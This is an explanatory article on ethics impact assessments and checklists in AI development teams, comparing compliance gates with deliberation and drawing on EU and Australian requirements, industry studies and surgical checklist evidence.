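# Ethics impact assessments and scored checklists in AI development teams: compliance and deliberation

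## What ethics assessments are and how AI teams came to use them

An ethics impact assessment is a structured written examination of whom an AI system could help or harm, how, and what the people responsible will do about it. Companies and public agencies ask their AI teams to complete one before building, buying or releasing a system. In industry this falls under responsible AI (RAI), the usual name for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and related concerns. The team normally receives a form and a guidance document, and returns the completed form to someone with the authority to let the project continue.

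Australia's federal government has one of the better documented examples. The Digital Transformation Agency developed its *AI impact assessment tool*, a Word template in twelve sections, after testing an earlier draft with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024. One person, the assessing officer, fills it in. This may be a data specialist, or a policy officer from the part of the agency that wants the system. The officer first establishes which people the system will affect, where its input data comes from, how its output will influence staff decisions, and how the agency plans to monitor it. The officer may already know all this for a small project, but for a complicated one they consult technical, legal or policy experts and record in the form whom they spoke to.

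In the first four sections, the officer rates the system's inherent risks (those present before any extra safeguards) as low, medium or high. If every rating is low, a second person, the approving officer, can close the assessment there, and the project goes ahead with a plan for monitoring. If any rating is medium or high, the team goes on to the other eight sections, which cover particular harms, the people exposed to them, and the mitigations the system may need (measures meant to make a harm less likely or less severe). The team has to revalidate the assessment if the system's scope, use or operation changes materially after approval, and the responsible officer or governance body has to approve any changed answers.

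A gate is a point that a project cannot pass until somebody has completed or approved the assessment. In a company, the person who controls the gate might be a lawyer, a member of the responsible AI office or the chair of a release committee. Some companies have no gate, and teams just file the finished form in a shared folder.

### Four instruments

People use "ethics assessment" loosely for several things. For example, a bank team building a model to score loan applicants could encounter any of four instruments.

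A **checklist** is a list of items that the team does, confirms or discusses at set points in the project. Before the loan model goes live, for instance, the team confirms that it has compared error rates for men and women, and that a rejected applicant can reach a human reviewer. The team answers each item yes or no. This format suits steps that everyone agrees on but somebody might forget.

In an **open-ended impact assessment**, a team writes prose answers to questions such as "Who could lose access to credit because of this model, and how would you find out?" Two competent teams might give quite different answers. Microsoft's public 2022 template is largely of this kind. The team describes the system's intended uses, lists its stakeholders, and writes down potential benefits and harms for each.

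A **scored questionnaire** converts the answers into numbers and combines them into a total, a level or a colour. The bank's version might add three points if the model can reject people without human review and subtract two if applicants can appeal. A threshold is the score at which a project moves to a level with different requirements, such as committee review. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire for its own automated decisions.

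Many tools fall near the border between impact assessments and scored checklists. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. By contrast, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for researchers on EU-funded projects that uses no numeric scores. Users rate likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right and do not average across rights. A good result on privacy therefore cannot offset a bad one on discrimination.

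In an **audit**, people who did not write the assessment check whether it is complete, true and acted upon. If the bank's team wrote that it compared error rates, an auditor asks for the results, the date of the test and the version of the model, and then checks that the promised human reviewer exists. "Audit" also commonly means a test of the system itself, which does not require an ethics assessment. Under New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, for example, an independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and ethnic group.

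One document often combines ratings and open questions. In the Australian template, the ratings determine how much of the assessment a team must complete. Open questions follow, and an agency could audit the completed document.

### Where the forms came from

The impact assessment began in environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, signed on 1 January 1970, federal agencies must write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major projects and of the alternatives to them. The duty is procedural. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the law prohibits uninformed decisions, but that an agency that has properly examined the damage may still go ahead with the project. Other fields kept this procedural approach when they adopted impact assessments.

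Privacy regulators were early adopters of impact assessments, starting in the 1990s. The US E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to assess new systems that hold personal information, and since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required a data protection impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Impact assessments also developed from human rights law. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces this history to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the 2011 document under which companies are expected to look for and address the harm they do to people's rights.

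Checklists have a different origin, in aviation. In October 1935 the prototype of Boeing's Model 299 bomber crashed on take-off in Ohio because the crew had left a lock engaged on the control surfaces, though the pilots knew it had to come off. Test pilots then wrote short lists of steps for each phase of flight, and the practice spread through aviation. Surgery adopted it much later. The World Health Organization's 2008 surgical checklist has 19 items, grouped into three pauses in an operation, and trial results have varied by setting. Some items simply confirm facts such as the patient's identity, while others require the team to talk, as when members introduce themselves and the surgeon describes the critical steps to come.

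AI teams inherited both traditions at about the same time. By 2018 several large technology companies had published ethical principles for AI, but it was unclear what engineers should do differently because of them. That year Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil proposed a checklist for data scientists, and the company DrivenData released Deon, a small program that adds an ethics checklist to a project's files. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, also proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies that year, citing environmental and privacy impact assessments as models. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI in 2020. In June 2022 Microsoft published its internal impact assessment template and guide, which other organisations could then copy instead of writing their own.

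The two traditions don't fit together especially well. A pilot can see whether the lock is on, but nobody can tell just by looking whether a loan model is fair, and people who have studied the question for years disagree about what fairness requires. A fairness item on a checklist is written like a reminder, even though it covers a question that is still open.

### Compliance use and deliberation

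Compliance here means using an assessment to show that the team has met a requirement. Deliberation is a discussion in which people give reasons, weigh alternatives and can change the design or the decision. The same form, and even the same line on it, can serve either purpose.

Suppose the bank's form asks, "Have you considered fairness?" Two days before launch, the product manager answers "Yes, reviewed with the data science team" and submits the form. The bank now has a dated record that somebody answered the question, which may be all that its policy requires. The answer may well be true, but almost any team could truthfully say yes, because "considered" covers everything from a month of testing to a passing thought.

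A team could instead discuss the question in a one-hour meeting, early enough that the model can still change. Someone might ask what fairness would mean here. The data scientist has compared approval rates for men and women and found little difference, but a colleague from the call centre points out that recent immigrants often have no credit history and that nobody has checked how the model treats them. The team may still enter "Yes" on the checklist, but it agrees to test the model on that group and to send the group's rejections to a human until the results are in.

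The wording was the same in both cases, but they differed in who was in the room, how much time those people had, and whether an awkward answer could still affect the model.

Organisations have good reasons to use ethics assessments for compliance. One with two hundred AI projects needs some way to know which of them anyone has examined, and an auditor cannot check a conversation that left no record. The risk is box-ticking, which means giving the answers a form requires without examining whether they are true or adequate. Compliance use makes this tempting because a false "yes" lets a project proceed just as a well-founded one does. Meetings only partly protect against it, since a group can read fifteen questions aloud and agree that each is fine without discussing any of them.

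### Requirements and standards in December 2026

The nearest deadline is in Australia, where agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the government AI policy's impact assessment requirement for every AI use that meets the policy's criteria. Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). It is voluntary for corporate Commonwealth entities and for the defence and intelligence bodies it exempts. The first new requirement began on 15 June 2026, and the rest start in December (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

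In the European Union the relevant duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA, under Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, and only on some of them. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must carry out a FRIA before they first use a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, with critical infrastructure excepted. So must any firm that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an online copy of the provision, has six required contents:

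- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority and updates the information when it goes out of date. The deployer has to finish the document before the system goes into use, but Article 27 does not require a score, a meeting or the authority's approval, so the deployer itself decides whether to go ahead.

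None of this applies yet. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 on the grounds that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, which Article 27 does not cover. Organisations already using a high-risk system when the rules start must follow them only if the system's design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Civil-society groups objected. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a legal centre that had opposed the delay from the start, calls the delay the most consequential change in the Omnibus. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from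 a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the final text weakens the AI Act.

Deployers can already see roughly what they will have to fill in. Mantelero, a law scholar in Turin, proposed elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). The European Commission opened its own draft questionnaire for comment on 16 November 2026, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It accepts comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version once the Commission has settled it.

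The Omnibus changed the content of the duty as well as its date. If a data protection assessment already covers part of what the duty requires, a deployer may now refer to the relevant sections or copy them in. That saves work, but those sections may not cover enough. For example, a bank's privacy assessment may cover in detail how the bank stores applicants' data but include little on who gets refused a loan.

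A team that develops systems for others does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but deployers will probably ask it for something close to one. They must take account of the information the developer supplies, and in similar cases they may rely on an impact assessment the developer has already made.

Elsewhere, many teams meet these assessments through voluntary standards and frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must have a process for assessing how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and must keep the results. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting such an assessment. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, divides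 the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and puts identifying impacts, and their likelihood and magnitude, under "map". It has no standard form, so a company that adopts it has to write its own questions.

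## Deciding whether the assessment is a gate, a discussion or both

People answer a question differently depending on what they expect to happen to the answer. The bank's data scientist may write frankly about weak results for recent immigrants if colleagues will use the answer to plan more tests, but much more guardedly if it could delay the launch by a month. The bank therefore has to settle several things before anyone writes the questions.

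### What to settle before writing questions

An organisation has to decide what triggers an assessment. Requiring one for every AI project is simple, but a bank with two hundred projects will collect two hundred forms, many of them about minor uses such as sorting office mail, and reviewers will start to skim. If only high-risk systems need an assessment, teams have a reason to describe their systems as lower risk. For example, a team can call its loan model "decision support" as long as an employee clicks the final button. A common compromise, used in the Australian template, is a short screening form for every project and a long form for those it flags. Later changes must also trigger an assessment, because a model the bank approved for small personal loans may later be used to score mortgages.

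A team that does the assessment at the start of a project can still change what it is building, but it has no model to test and can only guess at many of the answers. If it waits until just before launch, it can test everything, but by then it has spent its budget and promised a date. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer conducted interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 US-based professionals who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One said that product teams nearly always think about responsible AI at the very end of development. This person had adapted by concentrating on fixes that a team can still make at that point, and spent less time recommending slower ones such as collecting new data.

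Somebody also has to write the assessment and keep it current. The product team knows the system well but would be judging its own work. A central ethics office may write a better document that the product team never reads.

An ethics assessment can have much less power to stop a project than the official process suggests. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a high-priority launch to help reduce its harms. The ethics staff were told that they had three months before the product shipped, and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

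Finally, the bank needs to know what happens after a bad result. If the only options are approval and rejection, reviewers will rarely reject, because rejection throws away months of work. It helps to have options in between, such as a release to a few customers first (AI laboratories do this with some models), a human check on every refusal, or a fix by a set date. In some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, ethics staff insisted on essential changes before release and spread slower fixes over the next few releases. That seems sensible as long as somebody checks that the later fixes are made.

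### The case for a gate

The main argument for a gate is that most people will skip an assessment if they can. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, saw this at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) practices. Between April and November 2023, they observed three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They also interviewed two champions (practitioners who promote RAI) and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers. They observed for about 22 hours and took more than 50 pages of notes.

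The organisation's governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules, and it coached people through them, but project teams still largely ignored the assessment templates. One data scientist, filling in a system design template, skipped the sections on fairness and validation and traced only the data sources she needed for her immediate task. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage has taught people to associate such concerns with race and gender, so a project involving neither seems exempt.

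One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them mandatory, which supports making the assessment a gate. But another team, which used the templates to demonstrate compliance to clients, completed them only after the work was done. With a gate, teams may likewise complete the assessment too late for it to affect the work.

The researchers observed only one organisation, and only its meetings and working sessions, where they took notes because they could not record. They may have missed discussions of harms at people's desks. But a much larger body of research supports the same conclusion. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of how people in companies do this work. The number of studies per year grew quickly, from two in 2019 to 37 in 2023 and 49 in 2024, with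 another 21 published in 2025 by the time the search ended that August.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Product teams set the timelines and budgets for this work, so the people doing it may run a superficial test for bias when they wanted a thorough one. Startups find the work even harder. Under these conditions, teams usually put deadlines ahead of a voluntary assessment, whereas a gate at least forces them to schedule some time for one.

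The figure of 120 counts papers, not companies. Many interviewees work on responsible AI themselves and have obvious reasons to feel short of support. The count is good evidence that the complaint is widespread, but it does not measure the size of the shortfall.

Companies have been moving towards gates. In studies from before 2023, Deng and colleagues mostly found fairness testing that depended on an individual advocate or followed a public incident. More recent studies describe specialised roles, established testing procedures, and mandatory checklists backed by internal audits. For some practitioners, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

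Ahlawat and colleagues heard that ethics staff at some companies first offered a release review as an option, "banging on virtual doors" to find takers. The review later became compulsory, with support from leadership. The gradual start gave the ethics staff time to improve the process and product teams time to get used to it. Product teams at one company now expect a responsible AI review alongside the privacy, accessibility and security reviews, so they have to think about potential harms in advance. Senior leaders at some companies read the documents closely enough to query data that looked cherry-picked. So a gate can make people think, at least where somebody reads what they write.

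Critics reply that a gate guarantees only a completed form. The data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study did only the minimum, even when managers directly asked them to take part. Deng and colleagues report that companies in finance, human resources and healthcare often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign people who know how to do it. Some researchers have proposed review boards as a remedy, but these are still fairly rare in companies and often lack clear authority or staff.

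In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA who later co-wrote the Deng review, argued that a law requiring these assessments aims to make companies consider social harms while they can still change the design, and to produce documents from which policymakers can learn. But only the company knows enough about its system to write the assessment, so it has a lot of discretion, which it will use as businesses do, to avoid liability and protect profits. Selbst expected early reflection to be difficult to achieve in the short term. He thought the documents could still be useful because policymakers can learn from an incomplete record. He also thought that writing them might slowly change how the industry thinks about accountability.

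If Selbst is right, a gate can be worth having even when it prompts little discussion, but only if somebody outside the team eventually reads the documents. Otherwise the likely result is symbolic compliance, meaning procedures that satisfy a rule without changing the product.

### The case for voluntary discussion

Supporters of voluntary discussion care most about candour. An engineer who needs a reviewer's approval has a reason to leave out a test that went badly. When no approval is at stake, the engineer can admit not knowing how the model treats recent immigrants and ask for help.

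The evidence for this is indirect. Many of the ethics professionals Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had no formal power over products, so they relied on personal relationships. Several said that informal conversations and workshops had led to productive collaborations. Nahar and colleagues set out to improve templates, checklists and audits, but came to think that the bottleneck was motivation. They then tested whether stories about unexpected harms would engage people better.

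However, a voluntary discussion tends to attract the people who need it least. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, the product teams that let ethics staff in often had members who already took a personal interest in ethics or fairness and had time to spare. A data scientist who sees no concerns in the project will not come. Voluntary arrangements are also fragile. When money became tight, some product teams stopped cooperating, and companies laid off several of the people interviewed.

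Existing research is not enough to tell which arrangement works better. Of the 161 studies in the Deng review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method. These methods are good for learning what practitioners think goes wrong, but only two studies ran controlled experiments. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and only nine included participants from Asia, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies building generative AI. To compare a gate with a voluntary discussion, a company could require the assessment in half its teams, offer it to the rest, and count the design changes that followed in each group.

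For now, a gate looks like a better choice than a purely voluntary assessment for practitioners with no prior motivation or formal role in ethics work. They are unlikely to do a voluntary assessment at all, but a gate will at least get them to open the form.

### How winning access narrows the questions

A gate needs support from people with power over products, and ethics staff usually have to win that support with arguments those people already accept. The most effective argument in the interviews was regulation. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a regulatory requirement, that overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. A regulator is a specific party to satisfy, and people can estimate the cost of a lawsuit. The harms that ethics staff worry about are often speculative, and when staff do prevent one, it is hard to show that it would have happened.

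Another successful argument is product quality. Business customers don't want a language model that invents facts or insults people, so reducing those faults is also good for sales. Some participants made this argument tactically, to avoid debating values, but others sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that works well for each user. Crises also help ethics staff, who briefly get much more control during elections or after bad publicity and can sometimes turn an emergency fix into a longer project.

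However, an argument that wins access for one concern doesn't help the concerns it doesn't fit. A product manager who worked on fairness said that without a legal risk in the near or medium term, and with a strong downside for the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another participant had worked on explainability until the team's goals shifted to compliance. Quality arguments are also less effective for small groups of users, because they usually depend on how many people a change affects. When an engineer wanted to promote local civic content, the product team resisted because it thought such a small share of content would not improve its main metrics.

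Sometimes a fix does harm. A company can reduce its own risk by blocking outputs that mention certain identities, but the product then leaves out people with those identities.

The bank could easily end up with the same blind spots. If it justifies its assessment by anti-discrimination law, the form will cover sex and ethnicity but may leave out whether the bank should market expensive loans to people already in debt, which could be legal. If it justifies the assessment by accuracy and recent immigrants make up 1% of applicants, poor results for them will hardly change the average accuracy.

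The legal argument is still worth making, since it seems to work better than any other. The bank can use it to get the assessment into the release process and also include questions that go beyond the law. It then needs somebody with the authority to insist on answers to those questions, because the lawyers will have no reason to.

### What happened when surgeons had to use a checklist

Large studies have counted deaths and complications before and after surgical teams adopted similar checklists under different conditions. AI development lacks comparable studies.

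Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the World Health Organization's checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The hospitals got a lot of help. Each had a local investigator leading the project, support from management, and a trained, full-time data collector. The researchers told the local investigators where their hospital's practice was deficient, sent a training video and visited every site. Each hospital also adjusted the checklist to fit its routine.

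From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry put pressure on hospitals to use a surgical checklist by making them report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, 37 of which had started using the checklist in April 2010. Nearly all the hospitals ran some special intervention or educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training.

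| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The changes were statistically significant in the eight hospitals but not in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit is still possible, but an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely.

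*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) is subtitled "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" Underdelivery would mean that staff marked checklists as complete without properly carrying them out. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance in every period after June 2010. The safety researcher Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, was sceptical of such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because patients whose teams skip the checklist may differ in other ways. Some, for example, will be emergency patients,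 who are more likely to die anyway.

The checklist may also have been less effective than the study of eight hospitals suggested. People often perform better when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect), and staff in those hospitals knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but staff could still have been trying harder whether or not an observer was present. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish. Urbach and colleagues pointed out that no randomised trial had yet shown a benefit, although the following year a trial in two Norwegian hospitals did find fewer complications.

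The patients also differed. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were ambulatory and a fifth were on the eye, so there was less harm to prevent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths among emergency patients either. Urbach and colleagues also used administrative records to measure complications, which may have hidden some changes.

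Urbach and colleagues looked for signs that compulsion itself was the problem by comparing hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener, with those that adopted it late. The effect was about the same in both groups. This doesn't support the idea that checklists work for willing hospitals and fail for reluctant ones, though the evidence is weak because early adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm.

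At one of the eight hospitals, in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after the checklist was introduced, even though staff were already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients and that figure barely changed. The introductions and briefings on the checklist may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have improved because they knew they were being studied, and at a single hospital chance could account for some of the change.

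The analogy with AI is limited because a sponge count, like the lock on the pilot's controls, is easy to check, and the hospital will usually know within 30 days whether the patient came to harm. Someone the loan model wrongly refuses, by contrast, may never learn of the mistake. False compliance should, if anything, be easier in AI, because fewer people can see that an answer is untrue. A company can learn very little from a 98% completion rate about whether its ethics assessments work.

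### A gate that consists of a dialogue

Stanford University has tried to combine the reliability of a gate with the benefits of a discussion. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). American universities already have review boards for research on human subjects, but those boards consider risks to a study's participants, not to society. A project that trains a model on public data may therefore need no ethics review, however people later use the model.

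Under the ESR, researchers who apply for a grant write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines reads the statement and responds. The researchers and the panel may then go back and forth to refine the description of the risks and the plans for reducing them. HAI does not release the money until the process is complete.

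The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. According to *ESR* (2021), it most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to include diverse stakeholders, possible misuse, and who is represented in the data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit future projects to the process, and 58% felt it had influenced their research design. Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who came up with the basic idea, recalled in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

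The survey was small and had no comparison group. Willingness to return is a weak test when the process controls access to funding, and researchers may overestimate how much a conversation changed their plans. Still, 58% is encouraging for a compulsory procedure, given how little the data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study did with theirs. The process has also lasted at least five years. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on that experience in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, which urged the US National Science Foundation to build similar reflection into its grants, but they run the process and so are not neutral judges of it.

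Timing probably accounts for part of the result. AI conferences conduct ethics reviews after the research is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted several papers on condition of changes and rejected one on ethical grounds, and that in 2023 the chairs of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 flagged papers. Reviewers at that stage can ask for a new paragraph on limitations, but they can't easily ask for a different dataset. An ESR panel can ask for one because it reviews projects before the research starts.

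It may also matter that applicants pass by working through their project's risks with the panel, rather than by showing that the risks are low. They therefore have less to gain from hiding a risk, whereas a scored form with a threshold gives them a reason to hide it.

A company would find this harder to run because its reviewers work for the same employer as the product team, often to the same launch date, while Stanford's panel members do not depend on the success of the projects they review. Reading and discussing every proposal also takes skilled people a lot of time, which is manageable for 41 grants but probably not for thousands of product changes. A bank could still use the method for its riskiest systems. For example, it might withhold the development budget for a new loan model until the team has spent an hour discussing it with a call-centre manager, a debt adviser and a data scientist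 from another department, and written down what it will change.

### Matching the design to the purpose

Many organisations will need more than one of the designs below. For instance, the bank might hold a discussion before development and put a gate before release. It should then tell the team at the start whether the release reviewer will see the discussion notes, because people will speak more freely if they know who will read what they said.

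| Purpose | When it happens | Who takes part | What a bad answer leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out which AI projects exist and which need attention | At the start of every project and after major changes | The project owner fills in a short form and a central office reads it | A fuller assessment |
| Meeting a legal duty | By the point the law sets, often before first use | A named owner, with legal advice | No launch until the document meets the legal requirements |
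| Stopping unacceptable systems | Before release, once test results exist | A reviewer outside the product team with written authority to refuse | Refusal, a limited release, or fixes with dates that somebody checks |
| Improving the design | Before the team collects data or promises a launch date | The team and people who know those the system will affect | A new test or a change of plan, with no penalty for raising the problem |
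| Making reluctant teams think | Before the project receives its budget | The team and a panel from outside it | Further discussion until the team commits to mitigations |

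## Writing questions that make a team think about its own system

The wording of the bank's assessment questions matters because a busy team will usually give the shortest answer a question allows. The layout of the form can matter too. In a 2023 classroom study by Johnson and Heidari, students played different roles in an organisation and worked with three assessment templates. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), the template's design influenced how the students perceived the risks and whom they held responsible for potential harm.

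### Four kinds of question

A yes/no item works well for a fact that somebody can check, such as whether the team has compared error rates for men and women, but badly for an open problem. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) found in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that most existing AI ethics checklists consisted of yes/no items. One item asked whether the company had a process for classifying and assessing its product's risks, and a company could truthfully answer yes without having found any.

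An open question, such as "How could this model treat applicants unfairly?", at least requires the team to write a sentence, but the team may write "Historical data can contain bias, and we will monitor for this". That answer is true of almost every loan model, and the team can paste it into its next form.

Teams find it harder to answer vaguely when they have to name a group or report a test result, because the answer then has to be about their particular model. However, they tend to examine only what the question covers.

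Most forms need a "not applicable" option, since a question about allocating credit doesn't apply to a tool that sorts office mail. But the option is also the quickest way to avoid a question. The data scientist in Nahar and colleagues' study who immediately said that the project raised no concerns would presumably have chosen it for every question. The bank can require a reason for choosing it, and can offer "don't know" and "not tested" as separate answers, so that a team that hasn't checked for a problem doesn't have to claim there is none.

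### Rewriting one item in three steps

The bank's form currently includes the item "Have you considered fairness?"

The first change is to ask the team to name a group: "Which applicants is this model most likely to treat worse than others, and how did you choose them?" The product manager can no longer answer "yes", and has to write something a colleague could dispute. The team might still name women, knowing the results for women are good. Asking how the team chose makes this harder, because the team has to justify its choice in writing, and someone from the call centre may read it and ask about recent immigrants.

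The second change is to ask for a result: "Of past borrowers in this group who repaid, what share would the model have refused? Give the same figure for all other borrowers and the date of the test. If you have not tested this, write 'not tested'." The answer might be 11% for recent immigrants and 4% for everyone else. The team can no longer answer on the strength of a passing thought about fairness, and to answer falsely it would have to invent a number, which is much more serious than stretching the word "considered". The figure is still imperfect, since the bank only knows who repaid among the people it lent to.

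With only these two changes, the team could report the 11% and launch the next day. So the third change is to ask what the team will do about the result: "What will you change because of this result, who will do it, and by when? If you will change nothing, explain why the difference is acceptable and name the person who agreed."

The new item could easily take a week to answer, so the bank can use only a few like it. The case for these changes also rests on reasoning about incentives, and none of the studies described below measured whether sharper questions lead to better products.

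### Checklists written with the people who use them

Before 2020, few of the organisations that published AI checklists had involved practitioners in writing them. Madaio and colleagues, who mention a Spotify checklist for music recommendations as one exception, worried about this because pilots and surgeons had misused or ignored checklists that other people had written for them. Airline crews, for example, skipped or combined items that they thought other checks already covered.

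Madaio and colleagues therefore designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services and consulting projects. They first conducted 14 interviews while drafting a checklist from existing checklists and earlier research. They then held 27 workshops with 38 people. Participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and put coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. The researchers revised the draft after each of the two rounds.

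The result, Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, has six stages, each tied to meetings that teams already hold:

| Stage | When a team might use it | One of the things to consider or do |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meetings to approve a product idea | Whether the system should exist, and whether it needs AI |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | What fairness will mean here, and how much deviation is acceptable |
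| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions | Test with diverse users, even if the prototype meets the fairness criteria |
| Build | Code and release reviews | Repeat the fairness assessment on the production system |
| Launch | The last review before release | Decide how the team will choose when to shut the system down |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Look for affected groups that nobody expected |

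Practitioners most wanted a formal process. Their teams usually dealt with fairness only when an engineer happened to notice something, and one participant explained that when time is short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". People who raised concerns risked a reputation for holding up the product, and some worried about their careers. With a checklist, they could raise the same concern because it was the next item on the list. Participants also wanted help knowing what to ask. One praised privacy forms that come with a row or two already filled in to show what a good answer looks like.

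Several of them also feared that teams would complete a checklist superficially and then believe that their product was fair, as had happened with security checklists. One warned that teams could easily game an item that required them to meet a certain number. The checklist therefore contains no thresholds. Its verbs are "envision", "define" and "scrutinize", and it opens with a warning that completing it will not guarantee fairness. (Microsoft's separate *RAI Assessment Template* carries a similar warning.) At most stages of the checklist, a team that finds a harm it can't mitigate is told to document why, make contingency plans and consider abandoning development.

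Madaio and colleagues thought the main benefit of such a checklist might be discussion that would otherwise not happen. They thought checklists in structural engineering were a closer parallel than those in aviation, because structural engineers use them to make sure the right people have met and talked about risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance.

The argument is reasonable, but the study did not test it. The participants described what they expected from a checklist, and they had volunteered for research on AI fairness, so they were probably more willing to discuss it than most of their colleagues. There is also little research on whether structural engineering checklists work. Even these volunteers thought some items looked difficult. Most expected it would be hard to get input from the people a system affects, and several said their teams tracked revenue and speed after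 launch but not fairness.

### The work of adapting a checklist

The checklist was meant as a starting point, and teams were supposed to add, revise and remove items. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each and asked them to adapt the checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. Three had used this checklist before and one had used Deon, so for most of the others the exercise was hypothetical.

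People often disagreed about which items to keep, change or remove. Those working in healthcare had to add rules on patient data. Others wanted to regroup the items by theme or move them into their team's task-tracking software. In such software, a task often counts as finished once somebody closes it, but a team may need to return to a fairness question several times.

They also had to turn each item into something a person could do. One participant loved the prompt about whom the system gives power to and takes power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" At the bank, the team might answer that the model takes discretion away from branch staff, who could previously overrule a refusal. The task would then be to decide whether staff should keep that power. Someone has to think of that task, find a person to do it and argue for its place among the team's other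 priorities.

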